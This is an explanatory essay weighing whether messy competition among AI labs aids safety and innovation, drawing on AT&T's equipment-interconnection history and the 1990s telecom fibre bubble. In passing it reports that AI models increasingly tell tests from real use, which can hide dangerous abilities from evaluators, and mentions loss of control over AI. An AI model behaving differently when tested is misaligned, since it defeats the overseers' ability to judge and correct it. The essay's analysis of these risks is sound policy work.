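# Is a messy, competitive AI market good for safety and innovation?

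## The argument for messy competition and the argument against it

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A larger group of companies follows some months behind, often with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These companies undercut one another on price, hire away one another's staff and sue one another, and some of them fail.

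Messy competition here means a market with several rivals, sharply falling prices, some bankruptcies, courts that settle disputes, and no central planner or dominant firm. Its defenders think it is the healthiest default for a new technology. Critics think rivalry makes developers cut testing and weaken safeguards, and that this matters more for AI than it did for telephones or web browsers. The two sides often don't address each other's arguments, because defenders tend to measure innovation (better and cheaper products) while critics measure safety (harm avoided), and a market can do well on one and badly on the other.

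### The case for many rivals

Defenders of messy competition usually begin by arguing that nobody knows the best way to improve AI. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) observe that even leading experts disagree deeply about this, and conclude that the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies place large bets, most of which will be wasteful. A planner places one bet, and if it is a bad one, customers can't tell by comparing its product with a rival's. The same reasoning applies to safety. Nobody knows the best way to make AI safe either, and a regulator who writes today's method into law may keep out a better one.

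When several firms sell close substitutes, each cuts its price to win customers from the others, and most of the gain from the technology goes to users. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, made this case in a New York Times essay in February 2026, though he had once expected AI to drift toward monopoly. The Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong*, a short notice of the essay, lists his reasons for changing his mind: customers switch easily, open models are available, and costs have dropped steeply. Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future among many, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year in 2045 and keep about 1 percent of it as profit, roughly the margin of an American grocery store, while almost all the benefit goes to others.

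In this view, bankruptcy is useful because a company that fails frees its engineers, chips and investors' money for a company with a better idea. Incumbents can lose even when they look unbeatable. Goldstein and Salib recount how OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which in 2017 had just invented the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, and had plenty of money and enormous computing capacity.

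Courts also give firms a reason to prevent harm by enforcing liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. This doesn't require legislators to foresee what the harm will be. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that a common answer to people who worry about speed is that companies that fail to make their products safe may face civil or criminal liability.

The last step concerns power more than economics. Some technologists describe two futures. In the "singleton" future, one immensely powerful system keeps everyone safe, and the people who build it first are also the most trustworthy. In the "plural" future, nearly everyone has access to capable AI from many sources, and users and developers act as checks on one another. Supporters of the plural future expect accidents and misuse. But they argue that concentrated power produced some of the last century's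 worst catastrophes, while the fear of runaway AI still rests largely on thought experiments. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants fewer people to have the technology. The economist Tyler Cowen holds a milder version of this view. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026), he hopes that all the leading labs, including Meta and Google, roughly tie for first place. The same worry about concentrated power arises when people propose slowing AI down. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) quotes critics who expect a slowdown to entrench the leading labs.

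None of this shows that rivals compete on safety in particular. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, written for the Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas, the lawyer Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that competition makes AI safer under two conditions. Buyers must understand how likely and how severe a product's risks are, and they must have a real range of models to choose from, differing in safety, price and ability. A company that wants a safe model can then buy one, and labs will make what sells. Frazier suggests that corporate buyers may already be slower to adopt Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, than some versions of ChatGPT of comparable ability, because they worry about Grok's risks. He thinks that buyers' knowledge is improving but that the variety of models falls far short of what is needed.

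Frazier's historical evidence is weaker than his logic. He compares Western Union, the company that came to dominate the American telegraph, with what he calls a more competitive Europe. Sending twenty words cost 25 cents in England, while sending ten cost 38 cents in the United States, three times as much per word. But the British Post Office had run the inland telegraph as a state monopoly since 1870, so the low English price supports public planning, or at least doesn't support competition. The comparison also concerns price, not safety.

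The defenders also make large concessions. Frazier grants that having many labs at the frontier may make the worst outcomes more likely, such as loss of control over an AI system or the theft of a model's parameters. He accepts that risk because he thinks stagnation is certain under a few protected firms. Furman allows that the AI market may even be too competitive, and that competition also delivers harmful products when people want them. This second concession also weakens Frazier's argument, because his mechanism gives buyers the level of safety they are willing to pay for. If they want a chatbot that flatters them or an image generator that makes fake nudes of strangers, strong competition will make those products better.

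### The case against

The opposing argument needs four premises, each fairly modest.

1. Safety costs time. Safety investment means the money, computing power, staff and time that a company spends on finding and reducing the harm its product may do, and every week of testing is a week without the product on sale.
2. Rivals gain from that time. They can release first and take the customers, and some of the lead may last (economists speak of a first-mover advantage).
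3. Much of the harm falls on outsiders, people who neither made the product nor bought it.
4. Nobody can correct a catastrophe afterwards.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research by more than a hundred experts with nominees from over 30 countries, discusses the first three as market failures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a lab which delays a release for extra tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example of harm to outsiders is a sexual image made of a real person without consent, where neither the user nor the company had to take the harm to the victim into account.

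Economists call such a cost an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller don't count it. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a lab $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would have hit the lab through lost customers and $45 million would have hit strangers. Society would gain $40 million from the test, but the lab would lose $5 million, so it skips the test. If courts reliably charged the lab for the full $50 million, it would run the test, which is why so much of the dispute is about liability.

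A monopolist would skip the test as well, because the externality exists with one firm or with ten, though critics of competition sometimes write as if rivalry created it. Rivalry makes waiting more expensive. If the month of delay also sends $20 million of business to a competitor, the test costs $30 million, and the lab may now drop even precautions that would have protected its own customers. When every lab reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its safety investment because the others do, until all invest less than they would jointly choose. The number of firms also matters because a disaster that turned the public against AI would cost a lone supplier its whole business, while one firm among ten would bear only part of the industry's loss.

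AI labs have both financial and ethical reasons not to wait. Cowen, who likes competition, thinks the heads of the leading labs sincerely worry about safety but worry even more that somebody else will win, since each believes the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. He finds this reassuringly ordinary. A critic could find it alarming, because people who think their rivals are dangerous have an ethical excuse for hurrying. Mills stresses the financial pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions and must justify those valuations with ever better models.

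Frazier's condition that buyers can judge risk looks doubtful for the most serious dangers. Developers know what went wrong in training and how a model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that much of this stays undisclosed. Even the labs may miss a dangerous ability before release, because models have become better at telling a test from real use. Buyers can find out that a chatbot invents legal citations, but hardly any can find out whether it would help a persistent amateur make a pathogen. Most buyers would also not be the ones harmed if it did.

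The step about lawsuits has its own problems. Developing an AI model, building an application on it, deploying that application and using it may each involve a different party, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing law can assign responsibility among them. A company also can't pay more than it has. If a lab with $50 billion in assets causes $1 trillion of damage, bankruptcy limits its loss to 5 percent of the total, so the threat of a lawsuit supplies at most 5 percent of the incentive it should. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophe as a partial remedy, with insurers enforcing minimum precautions. The same paper notes that in markets where firms often fail, young companies feel pressure to survive as well as to win. A firm three months from running out of cash has little reason to fear a judgment that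 will arrive in three years. The bankruptcies that move staff and capital to better uses may therefore make some firms more reckless as they near failure.

Still, the critics' conclusion does not follow from their premises in every market. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI might cause disaster, warns that competitive pressure can lead to earlier release and less evaluation, but adds that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can change the outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts. One respondent commented that market forces will probably push firms to release models even when they know that outsized harms are likely. Another expected developers to fear a backlash and so want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the American reactor accident of 1979.

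Theoretical work is also divided. Formal models of racing developers often find that competition reduces safety. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy reports one such finding in *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence*, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result that splitting up an industry shifts its resources toward speed. But Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, while the model provider may invest too little because part of the benefit goes to others. The effect of competition may therefore depend on where in the supply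 chain it occurs, and the frontier labs are at the top.

The fourth premise, that nobody can correct a catastrophe, is the main support for the claim that AI is different. Car makers also cut corners, but the world learned from the crashes. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half of them gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These estimates are opinions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, but they make it hard to dismiss the possibility as a fringe concern. With stakes this high, even a small chance would be a strong argument against relying on a system that learns from its accidents.

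### Why innovation is a separate question

Even if the critics are right about safety, it is still unclear whether messy competition produces more or better inventions. Economists have debated that question since long before AI.

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow gave the classic reason to expect little innovation from a monopolist, which is that a new product would partly replace the firm's existing sales. If the firm earns $80 million a year now and would earn $100 million with an invention, the invention is worth $20 million a year to it, compared with $100 million to a newcomer that earns nothing now. Joseph Schumpeter had argued in the 1940s that size has advantages, because research is expensive and often fails, and a firm with market power has the profits to pay for it and some assurance that imitators will not immediately take the reward.

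The history of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, supports both men's arguments. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, notes that income from long-distance calls helped Bell Labs, the company's research arm, do basic science with no immediate payoff, including work that led to the semiconductor. But AT&T also kept the answering machine and the speakerphone off the market for fear that they would hurt its existing business. After an antitrust settlement in 1956 opened more than 7,800 of its patents to other companies, follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by about 15 percent.

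The best-known attempt to use data to reconcile Arrow and Schumpeter is *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues. They studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in seventeen industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus each industry's average profit margin, after allowing for the cost of capital. An industry scores 1 when firms sell at cost, and lower when they have power over prices. Across 354 industry-years, innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an upside-down U. The peak is near the median industry, at a score of about 0.95, or a margin of around 5 percent of sales.

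In their explanation, a firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much more it would earn afterwards. When two firms are level in technology, fierce competition reduces their current profits, so both have more to gain from pulling ahead and invest to do so. A firm that has fallen behind already earns little and would face a price war if it caught up, so more competition discourages it from investing. Where competition is mild, more industries consist of level firms and the incentive to escape competition prevails, while intense competition leaves more industries with a leader and a discouraged follower.

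One objection is that causation may run backwards, since a successful inventor can drive out its rivals and so reduce competition. To address this, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that affected British industries at different times: privatizations, the European single market, and orders from the monopolies commission. The curve kept its shape. It also did so when they replaced patents with research spending, though that sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

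Goldstein and Salib apply this curve to AI. They first dispute that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Training a leading model is expensive, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of matching a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost a follower about $12.5 million two years later. They also think a large user base no longer gives a decisive advantage, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems with checkable answers, in training environments that engineers build. On their account, a handful of frontier firms therefore earn high profits briefly, until cheaper followers compete those profits away. They suspect this is close to the top of the curve, where firms have enough market power to be rewarded for the next advance but not enough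 to ease off.

Corrigan instead expects the industry to become less competitive, because large technology companies control computing power, data and the channels through which products reach customers. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave the markets for chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Nobody can place AI on the British curve, because the frontier labs lose money, mostly through heavy spending on research and growth, and a firm that sells below cost falls outside its scale. If the market is too competitive, as Furman thinks possible, AI would lie past the curve's peak.

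More importantly, the curve measures only patents. A lab can invent faster and test less in the same year, and a count of its inventions would show only the improvement. Goldstein and Salib recognize this limit, calling the danger of advanced AI "orthogonal to the question of market power". They include attacks with biological weapons and systems beyond human control among the negative externalities, and want governments to regulate them with tools other than antitrust law.

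### What would count as evidence

Harms can be sorted by whether anyone can learn from them. Bounded product harm affects people a court can identify, is small enough for the company to pay for, and leaves time to change the product. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is one example, though it may be terrible for the patient. Irreversible shared harm affects customers, competitors and bystanders, and no payment or redesign can undo it. A permanent loss of human control over AI would be the extreme case, and a pandemic that began with a model's help would come close. Large cyberattacks fall in between, because victims can rebuild but the damage may cost more than any one company owns.

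When the possible harm is bounded, ordinary history can help test both arguments. The case for messy competition would be stronger if buyers left a less safe product for a safer one of similar price and ability, if a lawsuit changed how a company tested its next release, or if rivals fixed a danger that a monopolist had neglected. The case against it would be stronger if records showed that a company shortened its tests because a competitor was about to launch, or weakened a published safeguard and gave a competitor's behaviour as the reason. A harmful product alone proves little, because a monopolist would also ignore harm to outsiders. The most informative comparison would follow one company through periods of strong and weak competition. Falling prices are relevant to innovation but not to safety.

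The track record is nearly useless for judging the risk of irreversible harm, and even a decade without a catastrophe should reassure us little. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 percent a year, ten years would pass without one about nine times in ten. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments may choose ineffective measures if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof. The remaining evidence is indirect, most importantly whether a lab holds back a model that did badly in safety tests while its competitors are ready to release theirs.

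Having many AI models protects a society better than having one only if the models fail in different ways, so that a flaw in one doesn't affect the others. Researchers can test whether they do without waiting for a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues note that a few models already underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, where one fault can spread to every product that depends on the same model. They also cite research suggesting that models from separate developers come to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. If that holds generally, models from ten rival labs could differ in price but have much the same vulnerability.

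## The American telephone network: safety as an argument for monopoly

For decades AT&T argued that letting customers attach other companies' equipment would harm the telephone network. Some of the dangers it described were real, but it also cited them to keep out products that harmed nobody.

*Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit in a rival's lawsuit against AT&T, gives the fullest account of both sides. Before 1956 AT&T ran all long-distance service, and local service in areas with over 80 percent of the country's telephones. Regulators considered that monopoly lawful. AT&T also had a monopoly on the telephones themselves, which it kept through its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with regulators. The tariffs forbade customers to attach anything AT&T hadn't supplied, and AT&T cut off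 people who did. The justification was an externality. A telephone sends electrical signals into a shared network, so one person's bad telephone can spoil other people's calls. State regulators accepted this argument, as did the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) after 1934.

### Two harmless devices

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 of them since 1921. AT&T told dealers and users that the cup broke its rules, and some dealers stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, and seven years later the commission sided with AT&T.

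By that point the commission had accepted that the cup did no physical damage. AT&T had suggested that the clumsy attachment would leave more telephones off the hook, but the commission thought this largely conjectural. The remaining objection was that a person speaking into the cup could sound quieter and somewhat distorted. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit pointed out that a caller gets much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that only the two people on the call notice. The court overturned the commission's decision, holding that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

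The FCC then ordered AT&T to allow any device that didn't harm its staff, its equipment or other people's service. AT&T rewrote its tariff, but still barred devices that had a direct electrical connection to its lines or linked them to another communications system.

The second ban covered the Carterfone, which the Texan inventor Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. Its cradle held a telephone handset and passed sound between the handset and a two-way radio, so someone on an oil rig could talk to an office or a relative. Carter had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966.

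AT&T now argued much more broadly that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. It said that outside equipment would divide the responsibility for faults, and that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that Bernard Strassburg, the FCC official who handled the matter, required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, not merely how it might inconvenience its users. The hearing examiner found only one trivial incident of harm.

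The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the whole ban because it covered harmless and harmful devices alike. The FCC considered it irrelevant whether AT&T had known the Carterfone was harmless, since AT&T had barred it without regard to its effects. The FCC also invited the telephone companies to propose technical standards that would keep out harmful equipment.

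### The harms that were real

Such equipment could exist. At the FCC's request, a panel of engineers and executives studied the question. Some came from AT&T and its research arm, and others from companies such as Xerox and Univac. Their report, the National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), concluded that uncontrolled connection would harm the network, and devoted a chapter, *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, to the dangers.

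The worst danger was electrocution. Repairers worked barehanded on cables with as many as 2,700 pairs of wires, because the wires were too fine and too close together for rubber gloves. A faulty device could put 110 volts from the wall socket onto a telephone line, and the existing protectors usually wouldn't react to that voltage. But the panel thought this was perhaps the easiest danger to prevent, because the current could enter only where the device met the line.

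Signals could also be too strong. Long-distance equipment carried many calls at once, and excess power from one call reached the others as hiss, crackle or snatches of conversation. A severe overload could knock out service completely. AT&T's limit, measured at the local exchange and averaged over any three seconds, was 12 decibels below one milliwatt, or about a sixteenth of a milliwatt. Unlike people who are talking, people sending data have a reason to exceed it, because a stronger signal reduces their own errors, even though it worsens service for everyone else. Without an enforced limit, modem makers competing for customers might well have raised their power one after another, which is the race to the bottom that critics of AI competition describe.

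Billing faults happened because the network controlled long-distance calls with a tone of 2,600 hertz, well within the range of the human voice. A device that produced a similar tone could interrupt a call, disconnect it or cause a wrong bill. The equipment did not respond to the tone when enough other sound came with it, so AT&T required that power between 2,450 and 2,750 hertz never exceed the power present at the same moment between 800 and 2,450 hertz.

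The panel's remaining worry was that a device could upset the electrical balance between the two wires of a pair, and the conversation could then leak into neighbouring pairs. Grounding one wire in each of two pairs could worsen this leakage by as much as 60 decibels, a millionfold increase in power. The device's owner might not notice the fault, so it could last a long time.

All of these harms had measurable causes, and the panel judged that people with ordinary technical training could understand the limits and apply them. It found two remedies adequate: a protective device between the customer's equipment and the line, or a published standard with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. AT&T later told the Second Circuit that the panel had, on balance, favoured the protective device. But the letter accompanying the report favoured neither, and left the choice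 to people who could weigh the economic and social questions.

### AT&T's protective box

In October 1968, AT&T filed a tariff that let customers use a rival's equipment only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T would supply, install and maintain at the customer's expense. The FCC noted in 1969 that even the dial had to come from the telephone company. The commission let the tariff take effect but explicitly withheld its approval.

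The box was expensive. Higdon (1992) recalled in an online forum post, *Exactly What Was Carterfone?*, that the version for a home answering machine cost $100 to install and $5.50 a month, or $166 in the first year. Litton, an electronics company that had begun selling office telephone systems in 1971, argued that a home customer with one telephone would pay more for the box alone than for renting a telephone from AT&T. It said the cost also ruled out small-office systems of five lines or fewer, which made up over 90 percent of that market.

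Litton left the business in 1974 and sued. Its best evidence came from AT&T's own files. In early 1968, before the tariff existed, an internal task force had called such a box "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment. According to an in-house report from about 1971, outside equipment had long been on the network, and the telephone companies found it virtually impossible to cite cases of harm. A year later, another internal report noted that unauthorized attachments had multiplied without evidence of harm to anyone, and recommended dropping the box. AT&T also applied the rule unevenly. Two Atlanta hotels had the same brand of switchboard, but only the one that bought it directly from the manufacturer, instead of leasing it from AT&T, needed a box.

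John deButts, AT&T's chairman, told state regulators in September 1973 that dividing responsibility for the network would bring "a perhaps irreversible threat to its performance". The jury in Litton's antitrust suit against AT&T found that the company had opposed certification in bad faith. It awarded Litton $92 million, trebled under antitrust law to about $277 million, and the Second Circuit upheld the award.

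In its defence, AT&T said it had feared that running its own certification scheme would invite antitrust suits, and it blamed Litton's failure on weak products and on bribery by Litton officials. Several state commissions had also supported the box, and the appeals judges had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that everyone at AT&T thought the dangers were imaginary. But the internal reports are hard to explain away, because they show that the company knew it had no cases of harm to cite while it was telling regulators that the danger was serious.

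The states also had money at stake. In the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), state commissions said they kept basic home service cheap by overcharging for business equipment and extension telephones. If customers bought those elsewhere, the subsidy would shrink. This was a legitimate concern about who pays for telephone service, but it had nothing to do with electrical safety.

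### A published standard instead of a gatekeeper

In April 1975 the California Public Utilities Commission (1975), among the first regulators to act, allowed certified equipment as an alternative to the box. It also accepted a "conformance program" proposed by Pacific Telephone, an AT&T subsidiary. Later that year the FCC adopted a national programme, which became Part 68 of its rules.

Under Part 68, a manufacturer registered a model by showing that it met published technical limits, and customers could then plug in any unit of that model without a protective box. The protection was now built into the product. For instance, manufacturers had to design telephones that wouldn't pass hazardous voltages to the line. Those who didn't want to register could keep selling equipment for use with the box. AT&T also had to register its new models, although most of its existing equipment was exempt.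 If a device caused harm, the telephone company could disconnect it, but had to notify the customer, allow a chance to fix the fault and explain how to complain to the FCC.

The programme was still detailed regulation, with 112 pages of procedures and specifications, according to the History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*, an online history of the period. But its scope was narrow. The FCC later explained that consumer protection law and the market took care of quality and performance, so a telephone that made its owner sound bad could still be legal. The government stepped in only where a customer's choice could harm someone else, much as the Hush-A-Phone judges had proposed.

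Telephone companies and state commissions fought Part 68 in court until October 1977, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Office systems still needed built-in protective circuits until April 1978, more than 29 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint.

### What happened after entry

Demand for rival equipment was already large. According to the online history, over 10,000 of the boxes made for modems, which send computer data over telephone lines, were in use in January 1972. By July 1978 customers had 1.16 million boxes of all kinds. Direct connection then made it much easier to sell fax machines, home modems and answering machines. AT&T had once held back answering machines to protect its existing business. In 1981 Hayes brought out its Smartmodem, which plugged straight into the telephone line. The FCC (2000) expected about 2,400 businesses a year to file registration papers,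 at a total cost of $2.7 million, or roughly $1,100 per business.

The standard's clearest effect on prices was that buyers of registered equipment no longer paid for the box. If Higdon's figures are typical, the owner of an answering machine saved $66 a year in rental alone. It is much harder to tell how much the standard lowered the price of the equipment itself, because electronics were getting cheaper anyway and the break-up of AT&T in 1984 changed the market again.

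In April 1973, after studying 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment, state regulators announced that outside devices had hurt the quality of telephone service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Most of the customers' devices were presumably behind protective boxes, however, which makes that result weaker than it sounds. The FCC had better evidence in 1975, when it found no demonstrated harm from rivals' equipment that various users had long connected without a box.

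AT&T's general warning was correct in at least one case. In 1974 Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, and the FCC took its side because it assumed four batteries couldn't hurt anything. But Phonemate had designed the machine badly, and it could cause harm in some circumstances. The company quietly agreed to put a protective circuit from AT&T in every unit, and this small change was enough to deal with the problem.

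For the years after 1978, the evidence is mostly indirect. In its *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001), the FCC let industry write the technical limits and said this would not measurably increase the possibility of harm. It would probably not have done so if two decades of open connection had damaged the network. But it kept the requirement that equipment meet the limits, and Part 68 was still in force in June 2026. Nobody tried opening the network without a standard, so the good record is the result of competition and regulation together.

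### How far the comparison with AI goes

AT&T is a well-documented precedent for people who suspect that leading AI labs talk about safety to hold back rivals. Advocates of binding rules for AI can also cite this history. The FCC opened the market with a mandatory standard, which probably helped competition because a small manufacturer could prove its product safe without AT&T's permission.

Part 68 worked because engineers knew what to measure. They could put a meter on a telephone, compare the reading with a limit, and expect the result to hold for other telephones of the same design. Nobody has an equivalent limit for an AI model's ability to help someone make a pathogen. AI models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and users can retrain an open-weight model after it has passed its tests. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas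 a telephone company could disconnect a dangerous device.

DeButts's warning of irreversible damage was also easier to check than a similar warning about AI. Many rival devices were already on the network, and AT&T had a strong incentive to find and publicize any serious damage they caused. A few years of AI use without a catastrophe are not a comparable test of the warning about AI.

Regulators can use the same tests that exposed AT&T. Strassburg asked the company exactly what would break, and Litton's lawyers checked whether AT&T followed the rule it imposed on others. An AI lab that wants restrictions on its competitors should be able to say exactly what harm they would prevent and show that it follows them itself. If it can't, the danger may still be real, as it was for the barehanded repairers, but somebody else should write the standard.

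## The telecoms and internet boom: price wars and bankruptcies, 1996 to 2003

When AT&T broke up in 1984, it kept long-distance service and handed local service to seven regional companies, the "Baby Bells". MCI, Sprint and many smaller carriers then competed with AT&T for long-distance customers, while each Bell kept a near-monopoly of local calls. LDDS, a small Mississippi carrier, bought others so fast that by the end of 1993 it was the country's fourth-largest long-distance carrier. It renamed itself WorldCom in 1995.

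The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the rest of the market. New companies could build local networks, lease parts of the Bells' networks or resell the Bells' service, and the Bells could move into long distance once they had let rivals in. According to figures given at a U.S. Senate hearing, the number of new local carriers rose from 94 in 1996 to 355 in 1998, and their optical fibre grew by 72 percent in one year. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. New technology and new rules had arrived together, and demand became very hard to forecast.

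### The hundred-day myth

The most damaging forecast came from Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of WorldCom's internet subsidiary UUNET, who estimated in 1997 that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko traced the claim in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010) and showed that a software company had printed it in a white paper and the US Commerce Department had repeated it in April 1998. Dreazen reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* that WorldCom was the government's only source. People familiar with UUNET told him that it routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom denied any intention to mislead.

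Doubling every 100 days means growing more than twelvefold a year. Anyone could have checked whether that was plausible. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko applied a version of the claim, doubling every three months, to the known traffic of late 1994. At that rate, each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most users had modems with a capacity of 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

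Internet traffic exploded in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in the general public, and then roughly doubled each year. Odlyzko estimated that traffic on American backbones, the main long-distance routes of the internet, grew from between 2,500 and 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 to between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000.

Investors made a second mistake by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) puts the internet's share of long-distance bandwidth at only 10 percent at the end of 1997, with voice calls and private business lines at 45 percent each. Voice was growing by 10 percent a year and private lines by 40 percent. If the internet doubled annually, total bandwidth would grow almost exactly fourfold in four years, close to the actual increase.

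### Five hundred times the capacity

Over the same four years, American carriers increased their long-distance fibre fivefold. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, raising each strand's capacity about a hundredfold. Total capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold. Most of the glut came from better equipment, though the digging was more conspicuous. In Washington, a consultant told Gerena, each company was laying fibre next to what another had laid the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenches.

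Dreazen reported that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 percent in each of two successive years, or 88 percent altogether. By 2002 only 2.7 percent of the installed fibre was in use, though this figure exaggerates the waste. Carriers normally lay spare strands, and Odlyzko (2003), in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way*, found that internet backbones ran at only 10 to 15 percent of capacity because of uneven use, rapid growth and equipment that adds capacity in large steps. Still, in *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008), he put real investment in the American telecoms bubble at $150 billion, and considered the roughly $100 billion of it spent on long-haul fibre a waste apart from some indirect benefits.

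More than a dozen companies bet on the same wrong estimate of demand growth, whereas defenders of messy competition expect rivals to make different bets, so that competition can show which are right. Global Crossing, which built the first transatlantic cable not owned by a consortium of established telephone companies, also failed, even though it had planned on a more accurate estimate, with demand doubling every year. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, writes that its fatal mistake was to assume that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Instead, many rivals entered the market, inspired by the myth about demand growth. Global Crossing's expansion into networks on land also hurt it.

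### What the bankruptcies left behind

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002, with $12.4 billion of debt. CNN/Money's *Global files for bankruptcy* (2002) reported that the company promised to continue normal operations. It still had a working international network when it came out of bankruptcy in December 2003. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, which the Singapore government owned, had bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million, a price that valued the whole business at about $400 million. Global Crossing said the network had cost more than $15 billion to build, though Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* estimates nearly $4 billion, based on Global Crossing's regulatory filings.

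Even on the lower estimate, the new owners paid about a tenth of what the network cost to build. To earn a return of 10 percent a year, an owner who spent $4 billion on the network needs $400 million of annual profit, while one who bought it for $400 million needs $40 million. The second owner can sell bandwidth at prices that would have ruined the first. A failed investment can help later innovators in this way, because the cables still work and nobody has to earn back what they cost to build.

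Bankruptcy removed companies' debts but not the excess capacity, so carriers that had stayed solvent were also at risk. Dreazen warned that companies leaving bankruptcy without debts might undercut their rivals and cause a second wave of failures.

However, the bubble's cheap fibre probably did less to build the modern internet than people commonly believe. From talking to people in the industry, Odlyzko has the impression that carriers never used much of the fibre laid around 2000, because better fibre soon came on the market. He thinks they did use the empty conduit, at least in some cases. Carriers had commonly buried four pipes and filled only one, so they could later push new fibre through the others. This remains an impression, and he has asked other network engineers for real data.

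Cheap backbones also solved only part of the cost problem. In 2002, Odlyzko estimated that carrying all American backbone traffic cost about $2 billion a year, while the market for internet connections, excluding home users, was worth about $15 billion. The backbone cost around $3 a month per home broadband customer. Most of the expense was in the local connection, and the long-haul glut did little to reduce it. Services that send a lot of data, such as online video, probably benefited most.

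A failed AI company would leave behind equipment that is less durable than a telecoms company's. Fibre can last for decades, while AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years, so a buyer has to use them quickly. The building and its electricity supply are more like the empty conduit, because they stay useful for longer.

### Who paid

Shareholders' losses were the most visible. Between January 2000 and late June 2002, shares in WorldCom and its main competitors, AT&T and Sprint, each fell by at least three quarters. Some insiders did much better. Gary Winnick, Global Crossing's founder, had sold $735 million of stock before the company collapsed, according to CRN's *Global Crossing Emerging From Bankruptcy*.

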